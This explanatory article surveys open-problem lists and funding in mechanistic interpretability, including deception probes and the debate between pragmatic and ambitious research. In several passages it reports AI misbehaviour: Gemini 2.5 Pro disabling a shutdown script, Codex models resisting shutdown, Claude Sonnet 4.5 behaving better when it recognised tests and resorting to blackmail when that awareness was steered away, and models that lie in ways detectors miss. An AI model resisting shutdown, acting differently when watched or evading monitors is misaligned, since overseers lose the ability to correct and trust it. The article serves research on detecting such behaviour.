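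The team admitted that some of the ideas are vague, but one has an unusually good test of success. A researcher would take a small model trained on simple children's stories, look in its weights for every simple rule it uses, such as common word sequences and basic induction heads, and write ordinary Python code that follows the same rules. They would then compare the code's predictions with the model's, and the gap in performance would show how much they had failed to explain. This is the replacement test that Casper described, applied to a language model.

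Another idea is to return to image models, a category with no recorded work in the Coda table, by adding sparse autoencoders throughout AlexNet and labelling every feature and connection. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, has only eight main layers. The proposer hoped the project would finally produce a full description of how the network works.

### What followed from it

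Commenters answered a few of Apollo's questions, including whether sparse autoencoders learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so if a model represented hot and cold as opposite ends of one direction, the autoencoder would need two features. One commenter checked a 256,000-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations and found that such pairs were rare. In it, 286 features (about 0.1%) had a cosine similarity below −0.9 with another feature, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7.

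The same commenter used a paper they had already co-written to answer another question. Apollo had asked how much it helps to start training with the autoencoder's two sets of weights matched. The commenter replied that it helps tremendously, because far fewer features end up permanently inactive. The question was therefore at least partly answered when Apollo published it.

Other commenters objected to the questions themselves. The team had offered two explanations of feature splitting, which happens when a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several more specific ones. The autoencoder may be cutting one continuous feature into pieces, or there may have been many similar features all along. One commenter argued that these explanations are not really different, because a set of very similar features is nearly continuous. He proposed studying the question in a small network that finds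 the largest number in a list, and expected a junior researcher he was supervising to try this within a month or two.

It is hard to say what else came of the list. Apollo's post has no tracker like Bailey's, so nobody can calculate a figure to compare with Nanda's 14%. Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark partly fits a proposal for public tests of sparse autoencoders, but this may be a coincidence. Lee Sharkey, who proposed more of the ideas than any of his colleagues, was first author of the field-wide review of open problems in January 2025.

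### Old claims and unreported failures

Dating a claim helps people judge whether it is still active, but somebody also has to remove old claims. In May 2026 the Coda table still contained 12 claims made between April 2023 and April 2024, including five by Kunvar, who built the table. Only three of the 12 are for problems with existing work. A newcomer can't tell whether the others are abandoned, and might avoid a good problem because someone showed an interest in it three years ago.

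The problems also go out of date. Three entries concern a language model from CarperAI, and one still describes the model as "forthcoming". Nanda's 2024 warning doesn't appear in the introduction to either tracker, so anyone who went straight to a tracker would not have seen it. At least five people have claimed problems in the spreadsheet since he gave the warning, the latest in May 2025. They may have had good reasons, since an old problem can still be good practice.

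Having two trackers made it easier for people to duplicate work. In November 2023 someone used the spreadsheet to claim the question about training one network on several tasks. Less than three months later, someone else claimed it in the Coda table, which doesn't mention the first person. For the question about continuing sequences, the Coda table lists a claim from April 2024 and the hackathon project, but its note on existing work omits the paper from four months earlier.

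Copying between documents can also introduce mistakes. The spreadsheet is missing a beginner problem about modular addition, and that problem's row links to work on a different problem, finding the maximum of a list. The Coda table drops zeros from the ends of numbers, so problem 6.20 appears as 6.2. The market's creator named 6.2 as the one problem that only the Coda table listed as solved. He probably meant 6.20, the request for a program that finds induction heads, because the real 6.2 has no existing work.

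The trackers' biggest omission is a column for failed attempts. People can report only that they have started or finished a problem. Nanda advises that a project can flop and still be worthwhile, and the person who tried may have learned a lot, but without a record the next person to choose the problem can't learn from the attempt. Even a sentence such as "I spent two weeks on this, and the heads I found didn't affect the output" could save someone else two weeks or suggest a better experiment.

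A few small changes would address most of these difficulties. A maintainer could keep a single tracker, delete each claim on a problem after six months unless the person who made it renews it, and show when someone last checked that the problem was still open. When a claim expires, the maintainer could ask the person what happened and publish the answer. Volunteers may not have time for this regular work, so a shorter list with a fixed closing date might be more realistic than an open-ended one.

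## Deciding which problems should come first

Nanda graded his problems by difficulty, and Apollo's researchers admitted they didn't all agree on which of their own ideas were high priorities. Neither tried to rank problems by importance. Anyone who directs a team or spends a grant has to rank them, and since 2025 researchers have argued about priorities in public.

### A review by 29 researchers

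Sharkey and colleagues published their review in January 2025, and a journal version followed in September. The 29 authors include Nanda and several people who had set, solved or entered challenges, among them Casper, Heimersheim, Rumbelow and Bau. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. Apollo combined the contributions into one text, which doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author.

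The review sorts open problems into three groups:

- **Methods and foundations:** how to break a network into parts, describe what the parts do, and check the descriptions.
- **Applications:** how to use this knowledge to monitor, control, predict and improve AI systems, or to learn science from them.
- **Social and institutional questions:** how governments could use interpretability, which goals the field should pursue, and how to judge success.

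The problems with sparse autoencoders belong to the first group. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently lost much of the information GPT-4 used.

One problem in the third group is that companies can exaggerate the field's progress. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false.

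A newcomer would find the review harder to use than Nanda's list. It has no difficulty grades, and most of its problems come without a model to study or a first experiment to run. But it does explain how the problems depend on one another, which Nanda's and Apollo's lists mostly don't. How well researchers must understand a network depends on what they want to do with it:

| Goal | Breaking the network into parts | Describing the parts |
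|---|---|---|
| Notice warning signs during an audit | Partial success may be enough | Shallow descriptions may be enough |
| Flag actions that a model takes for abnormal reasons | Researchers must be able to recognise each mechanism | Deep descriptions may be unnecessary |
| Show that a model has no mechanism related to bioweapons | Researchers must find every part | Basic descriptions may be enough |
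| Edit one piece of knowledge without side effects | Researchers must isolate the mechanism behind it | Strong descriptions are necessary |

Researchers who mainly want better audits can start with existing methods, and Sharkey and colleagues think white-box evaluations are probably feasible already. If the goal is a guarantee about a whole model, researchers should first work on breaking networks into parts, because even excellent descriptions of the known parts leave out any that nobody has found.

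### Checking explanations

Sharkey and colleagues say interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but poorly predict its behavior on individual examples. They also repeat Casper's complaint about streetlight interpretability, adding that researchers have had less success with arbitrary tasks than with tasks they chose for their simplicity.

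"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", by Sharkey and colleagues, mostly suggests tests that resemble Casper's, but it also calls for explanations that account for a network's strange failures. Its highest standard is that an explanation should help people do a practical task that hasn't been cherry-picked, and do it better than the best methods that don't rely on interpretability. According to the paper, few researchers had attempted this, and current tools had not proved consistently useful. MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released three months later, doesn't test methods against this standard.

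One of their rules seems too strict. They consider the hypothesis refuted if two ways of describing a part of a network disagree. But Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of interpretations that fitted one tiny network, so a disagreement may only mean that both descriptions fit the evidence.

To test methods rather than single explanations, they want benchmarks for particular steps and benchmarks built on networks with known ground truth, such as compiled ones. They would also like researchers to agree on a few standard networks, much as many biologists study fruit flies. A good standard network would need little computing power to run, be typical of other networks, and have public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. However, researchers might develop methods that work only on the standard networks.

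### One problem in 2026: detecting deception

Among the applications in the review is the detection of dangerous behaviour, including deception, from a model's internals. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. If h is the vector of activations while the model gives an answer, a linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and flags the answer if the score is above zero. Researchers find w and b by training the probe on examples labelled as honest or deceptive.

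Sharkey and colleagues describe two weaknesses of probes for deception. First, probes need accurate labels, which require a clear definition of deception. Second, probes detect correlations. Features for deception may be active when a model reads a story about a swindler, even if the model isn't deceiving anyone, and a probe could fail to distinguish this from the mechanism that makes a model lie. They think such a probe could still help, since flagging both cases would at least catch the model that is lying.

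In its 2026 call for interpretability proposals, Schmidt Sciences judged that probes trained on labelled examples were the best available method for detecting deceptive behaviour. But it said that no universal detector existed and that nobody could reliably steer models to be completely truthful. Its definition of deceptive behaviour includes false statements, misplaced confidence, flattery, selective omission and tampering with evidence. These behaviours may have little in common inside a model, which could be one reason a universal detector is hard to build.

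Good test data is also scarce. Schmidt Sciences is running a lie-detection contest with the research group Cadenza Labs and NDIF, a project that gives researchers access to the internals of large models. Their *Red Team* invited teams to build datasets of "on-policy" lies, meaning lies a model produces itself rather than ones a person wrote for it. Each selected team gets $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing, and may get another $15,000 if it delivers what was agreed.

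### The pragmatic view

Nanda once hoped that researchers would come to understand neural networks deeply and reliably. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in 2025, he now thought the most ambitious version of this hope was probably dead. His team explained its change of direction around the start of December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its co-authors included McDougall, who set the ARENA puzzles, and Bilal Chughtai, the review's second author.

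The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to go well for humanity. It wants its research to pay off within about ten years and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. But the researchers argue that their approach would make sense even with more time, because people learn faster when they regularly find out whether they are right.

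They recommend starting from a "North Star", a meaningful step towards the final aim, and choosing a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models. For example, the North Star could be finding hidden goals in powerful future systems, and the proxy task could be an auditing game. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these fail. People can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that would show whether their findings are real.

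The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to derive a vector for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had expected sparse autoencoders to make such steering easier, but they did no better than the vector from two prompts.

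The second piece of evidence is the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It measured progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. Accuracy improved, but the researchers didn't know how high it had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. They learned much more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but concluded that the field had invested too much in them.

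In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

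### The ambitious view

A few days later Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that the opinion was his own. He wants researchers to aim to fully understand how neural networks work, and gives two reasons.

A model's behaviour may not reveal which of several explanations is true, for example whether the model is secretly scheming against its developers. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

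His second reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who knows only that a safety method has worked so far may get no warning before it fails, but knowing why it works gives them a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. He says every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone has thought of, so the field has to use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress.

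Gao's main evidence is his team's work on sparse circuits. The best-known circuit for indirect object identification, from 2022, contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also uses a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from all the training data instead of from the task alone.

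Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be interpretable rather than explaining existing ones. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He hopes researchers can eventually build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use what they learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

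ARC also aims for complete explanations but tests them differently. In AlgZoo, the test is whether an explanation can predict a small network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

### Is full understanding possible?

A commenter under Gao's post called the goal unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts doesn't solve this, the commenter argued, because a person would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if its researchers settle for explanations that are merely better than other people's.

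Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. ARC's version of the goal largely avoids the commenter's objection because humans don't have to be able to understand its explanations.

Google DeepMind's researchers consider ambitious work one bet among several, and want people to judge it by its results on practical tasks. They are pessimistic about two of its main approaches. They write that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away", and they see no sign that training interpretable models will become efficient enough to use for the most advanced systems. Gao would reply to the second point that a method can teach researchers something even if it never works at that scale. This is reasonable but hard to test, since almost any unsuccessful method might turn out to be a useful step.

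Supporters of ambitious work also worry that acting on a warning signal can make it less reliable. For example, if developers keep changing a model until a lie detector stops reacting, the model may still lie in a way the detector misses. One commenter argued that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be, and that a full explanation might be harder to evade. That seems plausible, but it is untested because nobody has a full explanation of a large model.

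Another objection, from a commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind's researchers agree that some people in the field should follow their curiosity, but believe that too many already do. The available figures are consistent with this belief but don't prove it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, while Wiblin puts the whole field in the hundreds.

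The example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports both sides. Researchers used a simple vector to find a problem that ordinary tests had missed, without needing a full explanation of the model. But it's unclear what the 8% measures. The vector may have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers think this is unlikely. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it resort to blackmail. To tell which vector shows how the model would really behave, researchers would need to know more about what each one changes, which is the kind of knowledge Gao wants.

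### The challenges each side would fund

Google DeepMind praises Anthropic's 2025 auditing game as a task that is really about understanding a model. A pragmatic funder would probably support more such audits, contests to extract secrets from models, and investigations of misbehaviour in released models. Work on toy networks, GPT-2 Small and models with planted behaviour would have to meet a higher standard, since Google DeepMind fears it could lead researchers to study quirks that don't occur in advanced systems. Casper's two networks and the monthly puzzles would be unlikely to get funding except as training for researchers.

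Even a good practical task can give misleading results. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail on a model that deceives people strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues against judging interpretability by a chosen measure of practical success. A pragmatic funder should therefore change the task regularly, or include cases unlike those used to develop the methods.

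An ambitious funder would choose nearly the opposite set of challenges. It would accept small networks, because solvers have some hope of explaining them completely, and would judge the explanations by causal scrubbing or a stricter test. Gao would probably pay for better explanations of sparse models, while ARC has already offered prizes for estimating the outputs of random networks. Neither would accept a solution that only named a hidden objective.

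The two sides could agree on some challenges. Google DeepMind accepts a successful prediction about an intervention as a proxy task if the phenomenon matters for safety. A challenge setter could therefore ask solvers to find a hidden objective and then predict what will happen when the judge ablates particular parts of the model. The results would show a pragmatic funder whether the audit worked and an ambitious one whether the solver had understood any of the mechanism.

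### What funders ask for

Funders' calls have a more direct influence than lists, because they come with money and conditions. These are some of the sums on offer:

| Programme | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | Detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models | $300,000 to $1 million per project |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million, per project |
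| Lie-detection contest | Datasets of lies told by models | Up to $27,000 per team, including computing |
| The Alignment Project | Research on making AI systems follow human intentions | £27 million in total |

In its interpretability call, Schmidt Sciences asks whether researchers can detect deceptive behaviour in models and steer them away from it. Successful tools must work in realistic situations and outperform methods that have no access to the weights. Schmidt Sciences would also welcome evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering based on interpretability. Projects can last one to three years, and applications closed on 26 May 2026. It calls this a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment.

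These conditions favour the pragmatic view. Research on how to train sparse autoencoders is out of scope unless the applicant also measures its effect on monitoring or steering. Gao's plan to explain small models completely would also be out of scope unless he connected it to deception. But the call is narrower than Google DeepMind's programme, since it excludes general-purpose auditing techniques.

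Schmidt Sciences paid for the review before it issued the call, and detecting deception and comparisons with simpler methods are prominent in both. This is probably the clearest connection between a published set of open problems and a large amount of funding. The review may not be the reason for the overlap, since deception was already a major concern in AI safety. No one can yet trace an award to a problem in the review, because Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have published a list of winners, though it promised decisions for the summer of 2026.

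Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave applicants more detailed suggestions in its 2025 call. One was to investigate cases in which models appear to deceive their supervisors without being prompted to. It suggested removing or altering parts of the input to see what triggers the behaviour, then studying how persistent it is and whether it is likely to cause problems in practice. Much like an entry on Nanda's list, the suggestion came with existing papers to build on and a first experiment to try. An applicant could do much of this work without looking inside a model, so a call organised around a problem can attract people who would not have applied for an interpretability grant.

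The Alignment Project, set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, is broader still. The institute announced the first 60 awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of it went to these projects, they would receive an average of £450,000. Interpretability competes there with every other approach to alignment, so the number of awards is weak evidence of how much the institute values it.

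The ambitious side of the field has less funding available for work toward its own goals. ARC's two rounds of prizes total $150,000, half the smallest grant in Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call, and only winners are paid. Grants pay researchers before anyone knows whether their idea works, so they better suit projects that may take years to produce a result.
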